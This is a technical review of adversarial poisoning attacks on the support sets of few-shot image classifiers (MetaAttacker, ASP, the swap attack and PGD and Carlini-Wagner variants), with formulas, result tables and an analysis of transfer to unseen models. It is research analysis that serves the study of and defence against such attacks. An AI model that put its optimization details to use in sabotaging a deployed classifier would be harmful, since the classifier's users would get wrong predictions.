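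Tan and colleagues use almost the same limit, 12 levels, but a step size of 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a single step is slightly larger than the limit, so two steps in the same direction take any pixel to its limit, which makes fine adjustment difficult. The researchers say they wanted workable poisoned images and did not look for the best settings, so their success rates may understate what this type of attack can do. The October 2021 extension adds weaker versions limited to 6 and 3 levels.

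They also tried an attack based on a method by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which has no fixed limit ε. It looks for the smallest perturbation that produces the desired error, by solving

minimize ‖δ‖₂ + λ · max(−κ, maxⱼ zⱼ − z_w), over all classes j other than w

Here zⱼ is the classifier's score for class j before conversion to a probability, and w is the wrong class that the attacker wants the classifier to predict. The first term keeps the perturbation small overall. The second falls as the score of w rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and stops falling once w's score exceeds that score by the margin κ. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

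The original method uses the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each pixel. Tan and colleagues got poor results with Adam and switched to plain gradient descent, with κ = 0.1 and a step size of 50. The step size is large to compensate for small gradients, since this version uses their actual values instead of only their signs. A pixel that matters little barely changes, whereas PGD moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the same amount. This attack also has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so its strength is hard to compare directly with that of PGD.

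### The swap attack

A simpler way to poison a support set is to make ordinary adversarial examples and use them as support images. Oldewage and colleagues call this the swap attack and use it as a baseline for ASP. The attacker adapts the classifier to the clean support set S, runs a query attack on each image in a separate labelled group, and then puts the altered images into the support set under their correct labels. Because g(S) stays fixed during the attack, the gradients pass only through the adapted classifier f, and the attacker needs no second derivatives, even for MAML.

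The swap attack alters each image so that a classifier trained on clean data would misclassify it, but the attacker's success depends on what a classifier learns from the altered image. The attack can therefore fail, as the one-dimensional example shows. Suppose class A's five support images all lie at 0 and class B's at 4, so the boundary between them is at 2. The attacker may alter one image in each class and can shift its features by up to 4. A swap attack moves the image from A to 4 and the image from B to 0. The prototypes are now at 0.8 and 3.2, but the boundary is still at 2, so no prediction has changed.

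A joint attack can do more damage with the same two shifts. If it moves the image from A to −4 and the image from B to 0, the prototypes lie at −0.8 and 3.2, and the boundary moves to 1.2. The classifier now assigns A's queries between 1.2 and 2 to B. It also correctly classifies some of B's queries that it previously missed, but these are fewer than the new errors on A's queries, as long as the two classes are equally common and equally spread out. Shifting both images the other way would do the same damage to B.

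In this example, the disadvantage disappears if the attacker controls every image, because a full swap puts A's prototype at 4 and B's at 0, making nearly every prediction wrong. Real features have hundreds of dimensions, so the example only illustrates why coordination should matter most when the attacker controls a small part of the support set. The white-box results fit that explanation. With 20% of the images altered in ImageNet tasks, the swap attack reduced accuracy from 52.2% to 42.8%, a much smaller drop than ASP caused.

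Oldewage and colleagues also combined the two methods, spending the first half of the optimization steps on a query attack and the second half on ASP, starting from the query attack's result. In another variant, they swapped the clean support images during optimization so that the poisoned images would depend less on which clean images accompanied them. Tan and colleagues do something similar with the other classes. Neither variant made ASP more effective against models other than the one used to compute it.

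### Who was first?

In their 2022 paper on ASP, Oldewage and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to poison trained few-shot classifiers. Xu and colleagues also present their attack, MetaAttacker, as a first, and it is earlier. They released it in September 2020 and published it at a data-mining conference in 2021. The ASP paper does not cite it.

ASP predates 2022, however. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2021) presented it in a workshop paper, *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning*, and Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2020 version with a similar title but give no month. The two groups may well have developed their attacks independently at about the same time, but September 2020 is the earliest date that includes a month.

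Tan and colleagues, who cite Xu and colleagues' attack, followed in December 2020. They claim to be first only in detecting poisoned support sets, which doesn't conflict with either of the other claims.

### The attacks compared

All four attacks in the table require a copy of the model or of a similar one. The joint attacks need more computation per step than the swap attack because they differentiate through g, but how much more depends on the classifier. With Prototypical Networks, the attacker can compute the features of the clean images once and reuse them. With MAML or Simple CNAPs, changing one support image can alter how the network processes all the others, so the attacker has to repeat much of the computation at every step.

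| Attack | Loss that the attacker maximizes | Data needed | Images altered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaAttacker, by Xu and colleagues | Loss on the clean support images | The support set | T in total, chosen greedily | High: gradients through g, with a separate trial for each candidate image |
| Attack on one class, by Tan and colleagues | Average loss on the attacked class over redrawn episodes | The attacked class's K support images, plus many labelled images of that class and others | All K images of the attacked class | Medium to high: gradients through g, with a new episode at every step |
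| ASP, by Oldewage and colleagues | Loss on a seed query set | The support set and extra labelled images of its classes | A fixed share, 20% of each class in the main experiment | Medium: gradients through g, for all altered images at once |
| Swap attack, by Oldewage and colleagues | Each altered image's own loss under the clean classifier | The support set and extra labelled images of its classes | The same share as ASP, replaced with altered queries | Low: gradients through f only |

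## Why does the attacked class fail whichever other classes are drawn?

An attacker who poisons one class usually can't choose the other classes in the task, and replacing one of them with a closer class can by itself make a few-shot classifier mislabel a query. Tan and colleagues nevertheless found that the same five poisoned images made nearly all of the attacked class's queries fail in tasks where the other classes were newly drawn. The poisoned prototype stays displaced from its class when the other classes change, although a query may get a different wrong label.

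### The nearest rival decides

Let a be the attacked class and cₐ its clean prototype. If the poisoned images shift the prototype by a vector v, the poisoned prototype is cₐ + v. The classifier of Snell and colleagues picks the nearest prototype, so it mislabels a query x of class a exactly when

‖φ(x) − cₙ‖ < ‖φ(x) − (cₐ + v)‖ for at least one rival class n in the episode

The attacker controls only the right-hand side, and the rivals don't appear in it. Squaring and expanding it gives

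‖φ(x) − (cₐ + v)‖² = ‖φ(x) − cₐ‖² + ‖v‖² − 2v·(φ(x) − cₐ)

The last term reduces the squared distance from the prototype to queries on the side v points towards, and increases it for the others. If cₐ is the mean of the class's queries, this term averages to zero over them, so poisoning raises their average squared distance by exactly ‖v‖², whatever the direction of v.

The attacker therefore doesn't have to aim at any particular rival class. Suppose features are single numbers, a query from the attacked class lies at 0, and the rival classes' prototypes lie at 4 and −7. If poisoning moves the attacked class's prototype to 5, the classifier assigns the query to the class at 4, which is closer. It does the same if poisoning moves the prototype to −5, on the other side of the query.

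The size of the shift determines how many rival prototypes are closer to the query than its own. In the earlier example, the query is at squared distance 2 from its own prototype and 3 and 6 from two rivals. If the last term of the formula is zero for this query, a shift with ‖v‖² = 1.5 raises the squared distance to its own prototype to 3.5, and the query is misclassified in every episode that contains the rival at 3. A shift with ‖v‖² = 4.5 raises it to 6.5, and either rival is enough to cause the error.

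A similar argument applies to RelationNet and the Cross-Attention Network, although neither uses Euclidean distance. In RelationNet (Sung and colleagues), a class's relation score depends on the query and that class's own support images. The Cross-Attention Network (Hou and colleagues) adjusts each class's features to the query, again without using the other classes. In both cases, the attacker has to lower the attacked class's score until at least one other class scores higher. Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, call models of this kind marginal classifiers. These models pick the class with the highest score, but the classes don't affect one another's scores.

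### An illustration with 19 possible rivals

The numbers in this illustration come from counting, not from an experiment. miniImageNet has 20 meta-test classes, so an attacked class has 19 possible rivals, and a 5-way task contains four of them. For a given query, let m be the number of those 19 whose prototypes are nearer than the poisoned one. The classifier gets the query right only if all four rivals come from the remaining 19 − m. If every set of four is equally likely,

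chance of failure = 1 − C(19 − m, 4) / C(19, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are 3,876 ways to choose four rivals from 19. With m = 5, 1,001 of them avoid all five dangerous classes, so the query fails in 74% of tasks. With m = 10, only 126 do, and it fails in 97%. From m = 16 upwards failure is certain, because there are no longer four harmless classes to choose. An attacker can thus make a query fail in every 5-way task without outdoing the three most distant classes.

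Zheng and colleagues apply the same counting rule to unattacked classifiers, using one large test to estimate how accurate they would be with fewer classes. A clean query also fails when a drawn rival's prototype is nearer than that of its own class. The formula gives a failure rate of 21% if one rival in the pool is nearer (m = 1) and 39% if two are (m = 2). In the tests by Tan and colleagues, Prototypical Networks mislabelled 34% of clean miniImageNet queries, roughly as if one or two of the 19 rivals were nearer for a typical query. Poisoning has to raise that number to about ten, half of the pool, to make failure almost certain.

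For tasks of other sizes, N − 1 replaces the 4 in the formula:

| Rivals nearer than the query's own prototype (m, out of 19) | 2-way | 5-way | 10-way | 20-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 21% | 47% | 100% |
| 2 | 11% | 39% | 74% | 100% |
| 5 | 26% | 74% | 98% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 97% | over 99.9% | 100% |

More classes make the attack easier, because each added class may be a rival that makes the query fail. They also make the task harder without any attack, so not all of the increase along a row is due to the attack. For example, a query with m = 1 on clean data always fails in a 20-way task.

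*Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (2020) explains that, when the pool of possible classes is very large, accuracy on N-way tasks is the probability that the correct class beats a single random rival, raised to the power N − 1 and averaged over queries. If 5% of all possible classes beat a poisoned prototype for some query, that query fails in 19% of 5-way tasks, 62% of 20-way tasks and 99% of 100-way tasks. Tan and colleagues tested only 5-way tasks, so the effect of N on poisoned support sets remains a prediction.

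The illustration assumes that the user's classes are a random sample. Zheng and colleagues concede that this is only approximately true, since people often choose classes partly by hand. Someone building a classifier for similar birds will include more of the dangerous rivals than random choice would, while someone who wants to tell a bird from a lorry may include none.

This explanation also assumes that each rival class's prototype is fixed. In practice, the rival's support images change from task to task, so its prototype may be closer than the poisoned one to the attacked class's query images in one task but not in another.

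Finally, m differs between queries, and the average failure rate depends on how m is distributed as well as on its average. If m is 5 for every query, 74% fail. If m is 10 for half of them and 0 for the rest, the average is still 5 but only 48% fail. An attacker therefore does better by moving the prototype moderately far from all the class's queries than very far from some of them.

### Tests with newly drawn classes

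Tan and colleagues trained RelationNet, the Cross-Attention Network and Prototypical Networks on miniImageNet and CUB for 5-way 5-shot tasks. To save computing time, they attacked only ten of the 20 miniImageNet test classes and 25 of the 50 in CUB. For each of these classes, they computed 50 sets of perturbations for all five support images, with ε = 12/255. They then put the poisoned images into new tasks, with other classes drawn at random and new query images.

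The attack success rate here is the share of the attacked class's clean queries that the classifier mislabels after poisoning, including those it would have mislabelled anyway. A rate of 25% is therefore little evidence that the poisoning had any effect if the classifier normally gets 25% of its queries wrong.

The 2021 study presents the success rates as bar charts, but the first version of Tan and colleagues' 2020 paper gives exact figures for two of the classifiers. They attacked ten classes per dataset, using both PGD and their variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The table compares the attacks' success rates with the classifiers' ordinary error rates, which are averaged over random test episodes, not just the ten attacked classes.

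| Classifier and dataset | Error without attack | PGD, same poisoned images | PGD, new images | Carlini–Wagner variant, same poisoned images | Carlini–Wagner variant, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelationNet, miniImageNet | 27.3% | 100.0% | 41.6% | 99.3% | 30.3% |
| RelationNet, CUB | 15.8% | 100.0% | 25.5% | 97.9% | 19.4% |
| Cross-Attention Network, miniImageNet | 21.3% | 99.9% | 72.6% | 97.5% | 28.5% |
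| Cross-Attention Network, CUB | 11.0% | 100.0% | 58.5% | 97.2% | 36.9% |

The same poisoned images made at least 97% of queries fail in every case, even though the rival classes changed from task to task. Under the assumptions of the illustration, a failure rate of 99.9% would require 14 or 15 of the 19 possible miniImageNet rivals to beat the attacked class on a typical query. The attack evidently lowers the class's score far below the level needed to beat a few of its closest neighbours.

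The 2021 study added Prototypical Networks and repeated the PGD attack with limits of 6 and 3 brightness levels (3 levels is just over 1% of a pixel's range). When the poisoned images stayed the same, all three classifiers were about as vulnerable as before.

These results support the claim that the attack works whichever other classes appear, but the attacker also drew random rival classes while computing the perturbations, and Tan and colleagues describe no test with rival classes excluded from that process. The nearest-rival condition gives some reason to expect the attack to work with excluded classes too, since when a prototype is far from its own queries, an unfamiliar class's prototype is likely to be closer to them. But the attack might do less damage if the user's other classes are all very unlike the attacked one.

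### The same perturbations on new photographs

The columns headed "new images" show results from a harder test for the attacker. Tan and colleagues optimized the five perturbations for the original photographs, then added them to five other photographs of the same class.

The attacks' success rates fell sharply. PGD made 25.5% of RelationNet's queries fail on CUB, about ten percentage points above the ordinary error rate. On miniImageNet, the Carlini–Wagner variant made 30.3% of RelationNet's queries fail, barely above the ordinary error rate of 27.3%. The Cross-Attention Network was much more vulnerable to PGD, which made 72.6% of its miniImageNet queries fail. Rates also varied widely between classes, and some still failed often. With weaker perturbations, success on new photographs dropped further, while success with the original poisoned images hardly changed.

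A plausible explanation is that the effect of a perturbation depends on the picture beneath it. For a small δ, the change in an image's features is approximately

φ(x + δ) − φ(x) ≈ J(x) δ

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives that describes how each feature responds to each pixel of x. The attacker chose δ to suit J at one photograph. Another photograph of the same class has edges and textures in other places, and therefore a different J, so the same pixel changes may move its features less far or in another direction.

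The directions of the shifts matter because the classifier averages the five images. If all five shifts have length 1 and point the same way, the prototype moves by 1. If they are at right angles to one another, it moves by 1/√5, or about 0.45, and its average squared distance from the class's queries rises by only a fifth as much. The original poisoned images seem closer to the first case, since they also strongly resemble one another in the classifier's features.

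The Carlini–Wagner variant may have transferred less well because it stops increasing the wrong class's lead once that lead reaches a set margin. PGD keeps increasing the lead, so the attack is more likely to still work when the photograph changes. Tan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the two attacks differ in other ways.

If the attacker can plant finished image files, the relevant columns are those for the same poisoned images. The results for new images matter if the attacker can add a fixed pattern to photographs they can't see beforehand, for example through a tampered camera app. Such an attacker would do better to optimize one pattern over many photographs of the class, which this experiment did not try.

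### One poisoned image or five

Tan and colleagues tested altering a single support image against only one model, the Cross-Attention Network. The attack's success rate fell on both datasets, and they conclude that altering a single image is not a favourable choice for an attacker.

Much of the drop comes from averaging the support images into a prototype. Shifting T of the K images by the same vector u moves the prototype by Tu/K, so the average squared distance from the class's queries rises by (T/K)²‖u‖². With K = 5, altering one image raises this distance by 1/25 as much as altering all five.

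Another made-up case shows how this could affect the success rate. Suppose a query's squared distances to the 19 rival prototypes exceed its squared distance to its own clean prototype by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 19. Suppose also that altering all five images raises the squared distance to its own prototype by 10.5.

| Images altered | Rise in squared distance | Rivals now nearer (m) | Chance of failure in a 5-way task |
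|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1 | 21% |
| 3 | 3.78 | 3 | 53% |
| 4 | 6.72 | 6 | 82% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 10 | 97% |

Poisoning one image has no effect here, but the chance of failure then rises fairly steadily as more are poisoned. Tan and colleagues likewise expected intermediate results from altering two, three or four images, although they tested none of these cases. Real queries differ in how close they are to a boundary, so one poisoned image would usually cause some of them to be misclassified. The Cross-Attention Network compares features by angle instead of Euclidean distance, so the figures are only a rough guide to its behaviour.

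### Poisoning one class to harm another

Xu and colleagues also attacked single classes, but the attacker already knew the other four classes in each task. They compared direct attacks, which alter images of the target class, with indirect, or cross-class, attacks, which alter images of other classes. For example, altered images of dogs might stop the classifier from recognizing cats.

A direct attack on MAML that altered all five images of a class cut accuracy on that class to about 10%. The cross-class attack worked best when MAML took a single gradient step. With five or ten steps, the direct attack was usually stronger, especially if the attacker could alter several images.

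Direct attacks also seriously damaged SNAIL and Prototypical Networks, but of these two only SNAIL was vulnerable to cross-class attacks. Xu and colleagues give the results for both classifiers on Omniglot and say they saw similar behaviour on miniImageNet. The three classifiers' results differ mainly because each uses the support set differently.

In Prototypical Networks, an altered dog example can cause errors on cats only by moving the dog prototype towards them, which works poorly. Wherever the attacker puts the dog prototype, the points nearer to it than to the cat prototype all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the cat prototype lies on the other. If the cat queries are spread symmetrically around the cat prototype, the attack can therefore misclassify at most half of the cats that the classifier would otherwise get right. To come close to half, the dog prototype would have to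 land almost exactly on the cat prototype. A direct attack, which moves the dog prototype away from the dog queries, doesn't have this limit and works in almost any direction.

MAML mixes the classes during adaptation. Its final layer has a weight vector wₙ for each class, and *MAML is a Noisy Contrastive Learner in Classification* (2021) describes how an adaptation step adds a weighted sum of support features to these vectors. With the usual classification loss, and up to a constant factor, the step is

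wₙ′ = wₙ + α Σ (1ₙ − pₙ(x)) φ(x), summed over all NK support images x

Here pₙ(x) is the probability that the network gives to class n for image x before the step, and 1ₙ is 1 if x belongs to class n and 0 otherwise. The sum includes the images of every class. Class numbers change at random between episodes, so before adaptation each of the five probabilities should be close to 1/5. Each of the five cat images then enters the update of the cat vector with a weight of about 0.8, and each of the 20 other images with about −0.2. The absolute weights add up to about 4 for the cats and about 4 for the other four classes together, so the five dog images have a quarter of the cats' influence on the cat vector. Every support image also affects the network's earlier layers, which all the classes share.

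Xu and colleagues don't explain why more steps weaken the cross-class attack. One likely reason is that the cat images are still clean. If the first step leaves the network unable to recognize them, their loss is high and the next steps correct the error. In a direct attack, later steps fit the network to altered cat images, which helps it less in recognizing clean ones.

SNAIL, the model by Mishra and colleagues, mixes classes the most, because no step confines an image's influence to that image's class. Each attention layer distributes a fixed total of weight among the items in the sequence, so if an altered dog image receives more weight from a cat query, less remains for the cat images.

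This mixing also limits which classifiers the explanation for redrawn classes covers. In MAML and SNAIL, the other classes' images help determine the attacked class's score, so changing those classes could weaken or strengthen the poison. The same is true of Simple CNAPs, where the strength of a poisoned image depends on the clean images around it, as Oldewage and colleagues note. Neither they nor Xu and colleagues tested finished poisoned images with newly drawn classes, so the evidence that a poisoned class fails whichever other classes are drawn comes only from the three metric methods.

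## How much accuracy is lost, and must the attacker know the model?

An attacker may try to lower a few-shot classifier's accuracy over all the classes in a task, not just one. When the attacker knew the model, altering a fifth of the support images cut this accuracy by more than half on most of the datasets tested. The same kind of attack did much less damage to a model that the attacker could not inspect, unless the attacker altered the whole support set.

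### MAML with up to ten altered images

Xu and colleagues attacked MAML in 5-way 5-shot tasks, altering up to 10 of the 25 support images. They limited changes to 8 brightness levels on miniImageNet and about 77 on Omniglot. The table gives average accuracy in percent after one, five and ten steps of adaptation.

| Support images altered | miniImageNet, 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | Omniglot, 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
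|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.5 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| 1 | 48.2 | 55.6 | 56.6 | 96.2 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| 2 | 42.6 | 44.6 | 51.2 | 93.3 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| 5 | 25.6 | 33.0 | 40.6 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 20.4 | 22.8 | 61.4 | 63.8 | 62.4 |
| 10, with random noise only | 62.2 | 64.1 | 65.4 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| None, but random starting weights | 23.4 | 23.4 | 27.5 | 46.6 | 52.6 | 54.4 |

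On miniImageNet with one adaptation step, the first altered image lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points and the second by another 6. Going from five altered images to ten lowers it by only 9 more. Later images have less effect partly because the greedy search picks the most damaging image first, and partly because little accuracy is left to lose. With ten images altered, MAML does worse than random guessing (20%). It also does worse than the same network adapted from random starting weights, so the attack has removed the benefit of meta-training. On Omniglot, accuracy stayed well above both levels, even though the attack changed the pixels much more.

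The miniImageNet figures cover only tasks on which MAML's clean accuracy was above 55%. Xu and colleagues left out the rest because attacking a classifier that has already failed would show nothing. This raised the average clean accuracy after one step from 58.8% to 63.3%. The selection doesn't explain the losses, because random noise on the same tasks lowered accuracy by about one point at most. But the figures are weak evidence of how much accuracy MAML would lose on harder tasks.

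More adaptation steps made MAML more robust on miniImageNet. With five altered images, accuracy fell by 38 points after one step, 32 after five and 26 after ten. A likely reason is that 20 of the 25 images are still clean, and the network can fit them better with further steps. The benefit was much smaller with ten altered images, where accuracy fell by 47, 44 and 44 points. On Omniglot, ten steps were no better than five once the attacker altered two or more images.

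Some of this apparent robustness may come from a weaker attack. More adaptation steps make the attacker's optimization harder, and Xu and colleagues used 100 attack steps in every case. A longer or better-tuned attack might reduce the advantage of ten adaptation steps.

SNAIL and Prototypical Networks also lost a significant amount of accuracy on Omniglot as the number of altered images grew, so the weakness isn't specific to learning by gradient steps.

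### Simple CNAPs with a fifth of the images altered

Oldewage and colleagues tested larger and more varied tasks, using Simple CNAPs on Meta-Dataset. Their joint attack, ASP, altered 20% of the support images in every class, with ε = 0.05. The table shows accuracy on the seed queries used to compute the attack and on up to 50 new query sets per task. It also includes results for the swap attack. All figures are percentages, and the last column is an estimate explained below.

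| Dataset | Clean | ASP, seed queries | ASP, new queries | Swap attack, new queries | Random guessing (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.5 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 65.3 | 11 |
| CUB (birds) | 71.4 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 50.6 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 25.0 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6 | 1.6 | 13.5 | 51.8 | 14 |
| MS COCO (everyday objects) | 44.1 | 2.9 | 10.8 | 29.2 | 5 |
| ImageNet | 52.2 | 1.5 | 14.8 | 42.8 | 2 to 20 |
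| VGG Flower | 89.1 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 78.7 | 11 |
| Quick Draw (sketches) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 41.3 | 57.7 | 5 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 90.3 | 58.8 | 68.9 | 85.8 | 14 |

ASP did more damage than the swap attack on every dataset. On new queries, the difference was 58 points on Aircraft and 16 to 18 points on Quick Draw, MNIST, CIFAR-100 and MS COCO. Optimizing the images together, through the adaptation procedure, clearly makes the attack stronger when the attacker has an exact copy of the model.

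High clean accuracy gave little protection. The classifier got about 90% of clean queries right on both VGG Flower and MNIST, but ASP removed 69% of that accuracy on flowers and only 24% on digits. MNIST and Quick Draw were the most resistant datasets here, as Omniglot was in the MAML experiments. All three consist of simple line drawings, in which strokes differ sharply from the background. Small changes in brightness may therefore be less able to imitate the features that matter, though neither group of researchers tested this explanation.

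Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount in the two sets of experiments. Altering five images in a 25-image support set, also 20%, removed 60% of MAML's accuracy on miniImageNet after one step. The experiments differed in their tasks, their limits on pixel changes and the data available to the attacker, so we can't tell from the figures which classifier is more robust. Oldewage and colleagues reported similar outcomes when they attacked MAML, Prototypical Networks and CNAPs.

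### When is the result worse than chance?

Oldewage and colleagues write that their attack can make predictions "worse than chance". This is harder to check than it is for MAML, because chance accuracy depends on the number of classes in a task, which varies in Meta-Dataset.

For most datasets, Triantafillou and colleagues draw N uniformly between 5 and the number of classes available for testing, with a maximum of 50. About 15% of a typical dataset's classes are available, which gives 15 for Aircraft and 30 for CUB. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each and CIFAR-100 has a hundred, according to *Selecting Relevant Features from a Multi-domain Representation for Few-shot Classification* (2020), and researchers use all three only for testing. The estimates in the table are the average of 1/N under this rule. For Aircraft, the average of 1/5, 1/6 and so on up to 1/15 is 11%. ImageNet follows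 a different rule based on its hierarchy of categories, so the table gives only the possible range.

Every query set contains the same number of images from each of the N classes, so a classifier that always gives the same answer gets 1/N of the images right, even if one class has far more support images than the others.

On the seed queries, the claim holds for most datasets. Accuracy is below 2% on Aircraft, CUB, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which is lower than random guessing would achieve even with 50 classes. Accuracy on MS COCO and CIFAR-100 is also below their estimated chance levels.

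Results on new queries matter more to a real victim, and there the claim is weaker:

- Aircraft, at 7.2%, is probably below chance. It would be at or above chance only if nearly all the tasks had 14 or 15 classes.
- CIFAR-10, at 13.5%, is about at chance.
- ImageNet, at 14.8%, could be on either side.
- VGG Flower, Quick Draw and MNIST are above 20%, so they can't be worse than chance in tasks with at least five classes.

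Whether accuracy on CUB, CIFAR-100 and MS COCO fell below chance depends on how many classes the tasks had. All three results are slightly above the table's estimates of chance. But *Enhancing Few-Shot Image Classification with Unlabelled Examples* (2020) describes most Meta-Dataset tasks as having fewer than ten classes. If these tasks did too, chance would be at least 11% and all three results would be below it.

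Accuracy far below chance shows that the classifier can still tell the classes apart. A classifier that had lost all information about its classes would still be right 1/N of the time, whereas the poisoned one gets 0% on Aircraft's seed queries. The difference between 7% and 11% matters little to the victim, since neither classifier is usable.

### Why new queries are harder to attack than seed queries

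ASP can adjust many pixels to fit a few seed queries. Meta-Dataset has at most ten queries per class, so a ten-class task has at most 100. If its support set contains 200 images of 84 × 84 pixels, the attacker alters 40 of them and can adjust almost 850,000 colour values. That is enough to move the classifier's boundaries just past particular seed queries, but a new query from the same class may still fall on the correct side.

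The attacker could try to reduce this overfitting by collecting more seed queries.

Most of the accuracy loss persists on new queries. On Aircraft, accuracy fell by 78.5 points on the seed queries and by 71.3 on new ones, so 91% of the loss remained. The lowest proportion was 68%, on MNIST. An attacker who knows the model therefore doesn't need the images that the victim will later classify.

### Attacking a model the attacker cannot inspect

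An attacker without a copy of the victim's model (the target) can compute poisoned images on another model (the surrogate) and hope they also work on the target. Ordinary adversarial examples often transfer this way. Oldewage and colleagues expected ASP to transfer well too, because the surrogate and target were the same type of few-shot classifier and differed only in their feature extractors.

Their surrogate was Simple CNAPs with an 18-layer network as its feature extractor. They tested two targets, both without the step that scales and shifts the surrogate's features for each task. The first target used the same network with the same weights. The second used a different 18-layer network, which they had trained on the same data under similar conditions.

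The table shows results on CIFAR-100. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy after ASP and after the swap attack, in percent.

| Share of support set altered, and limit on changes | Surrogate itself | Same network without scaling | Different network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, ε = 1.0 | 52.4 → 3.6 / 2.9 | 48.7 → 4.7 / 3.9 | 38.6 → 4.9 / 4.6 |
| All images, ε = 0.3 | 54.2 → 3.2 / 4.9 | 50.2 → 4.6 / 4.0 | 39.1 → 10.2 / 9.0 |
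| Half the images, ε = 0.3 | 54.5 → 3.6 / 6.6 | 50.5 → 32.7 / 28.2 | 40.1 → 28.9 / 29.9 |

With half the images altered, ASP lowered the surrogate's accuracy by 51 points but the different network's by only 11. The swap attack takes less computation and lowered that network's accuracy by about as much, 10 points. Without the scaling step, even the network with identical weights kept 32.7% accuracy against ASP. The swap attack was somewhat more effective in that case, reducing accuracy to 28.2%.

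These changes were also large. An ε of 0.3 here means 30% of the pixel range, or about 77 brightness levels. That limit is six times the one in Oldewage and colleagues' white-box experiment and almost ten times the one Xu and colleagues used on miniImageNet, though Oldewage and colleagues call such changes "mostly imperceptible". An ε of 1.0 lets the attacker replace the whole image. Transfer would probably be even worse with changes that a careful person could not see.

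Transfer was even weaker when the attacker altered a smaller share of the support set. With 20% of the images altered, again at ε = 0.3, ASP reduced the other network's accuracy from 55.1% to 51.7%, and the swap attack reduced it to 48.4%. On the surrogate, the same ASP images reduced accuracy from 68.8% to 32.4%.

Averaging may explain why the share of altered images matters so much more on an unfamiliar model. Suppose a class fails once its prototype moves by more than 4, and each altered image's features move by 12 on the surrogate but only 6 on the target. If the attacker alters every image, the prototypes move by 12 and 6, and the class fails on both models. If the attacker alters half, they move by 6 and 3, and the class fails only on the surrogate. An attack that moves prototypes much further than necessary on the surrogate can lose much of its effect on another model and still succeed,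 which hides the loss.

In the ImageNet experiment, the surrogate was the first network with its scaling step turned off. Surprisingly, the swap attack at ε = 0.3 reduced the surrogate's accuracy only from 52.1% to 46.3%, but reduced accuracy from 55.8% to 28.7% when scaling was turned on. This may be because the altered images' movements cancel out in the surrogate's feature space, as in the earlier one-dimensional example, but not in a different feature space.

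ASP also did less damage to this surrogate at ε = 0.3, where accuracy fell to 20.1%, than at ε = 0.1, where it fell to 16.0%. The larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does, so the optimization must have missed better attacks at ε = 0.3.

### Two explanations and four remedies

Oldewage and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor transfer. First, the attack may overfit to details of the surrogate, or to the particular clean images that share the support set with the poisoned ones. Second, the two models' feature extractors arrange the same images differently, so the boundaries the attacker learns to cross on the surrogate may be elsewhere on the target.

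One of four remedies tried for the mismatch between the surrogate and the target was to relabel the surrogate's support images with the target's predicted labels, so that the surrogate would imitate the target's decision boundaries. This requires access to some of the target's predictions.

The other three changed how the attack searched for perturbations. Two were the ASP variants described earlier, the "hot start" from ordinary adversarial examples and the shuffling of clean support images. The third, dropout, randomly switched off or disturbed the surrogate's scaling and shifting values to stop the attack from relying on them.

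The table shows accuracy on the different network for three of the remedies, using CIFAR-100 with half the support set altered at ε = 0.3. Lower accuracy after an attack means the attack transfers better.

| Remedy | Clean | ASP | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 28.9 | 29.9 |
| Relabelling with the target's predictions | 43.9 | 19.2 | 21.4 |
| Shuffling the clean images | 41.3 | 30.0 | 31.0 |
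| Dropout of whole blocks | 42.3 | 29.7 | 31.5 |
| Dropout of single layers | 38.3 | 26.5 | 30.5 |
| Dropout with Gaussian noise | 39.0 | 27.1 | 29.9 |

Only relabelling made the attacks much stronger. It increased the accuracy lost to ASP from 11 points to 25, but it helped the swap attack almost as much. Shuffling made no real difference, and dropout helped slightly at best.

Oldewage and colleagues tested the hot start on ImageNet, where it was no better than plain ASP and sometimes worse. At ε = 0.3, the different network's accuracy fell from 43.6% to 36.1% with ASP and to 36.4% with the hot start. The swap attack reduced it further, to 32.2%.

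They conclude that ASP never transferred significantly better than the swap attack, but their figures suggest a small advantage in a few cases. With relabelling, and with two of the three dropout methods, ASP left accuracy 2 to 4 points lower than the swap attack did, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. That is a small gain for the extra computation, compared with ASP's 28-point advantage on ImageNet when the attacker knew the model.

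The results favour mismatch as the main explanation, since relabelling, the remedy aimed at it, was the only one with a large effect. But the evidence isn't conclusive. Relabelling also gives the attacker new information about the target, which could help whatever the cause. And the remedies for overfitting may have failed because they were too mild, with block and layer dropout rates of only 1% and 2%.

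### What would a real attacker know?

Oldewage and colleagues argue that ASP can't be used in real life because it transfers poorly and attackers will rarely have access to the target's inner workings. This conclusion is reasonable for a company that trains its own feature extractor and keeps it secret.

In some ways, their transfer tests even gave the attacker more to work with than someone attacking an unfamiliar system would have. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) find in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that studies of attacks on unknown models often inadvertently rely on knowledge of the target's training data and number of classes. The attacker had both kinds of knowledge here, since the surrogate and the target had learned from the same data and the attacker knew the classes in the task. The attacker also had extra labelled images of those classes.

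The argument is weaker for classifiers built on a public feature extractor such as CLIP, which the attacker can also download. If the attacker correctly guesses which version of the extractor the user has, how the user adapts it, and how they resize and crop images, the attacker's setup matches the user's and the white-box results are more relevant.

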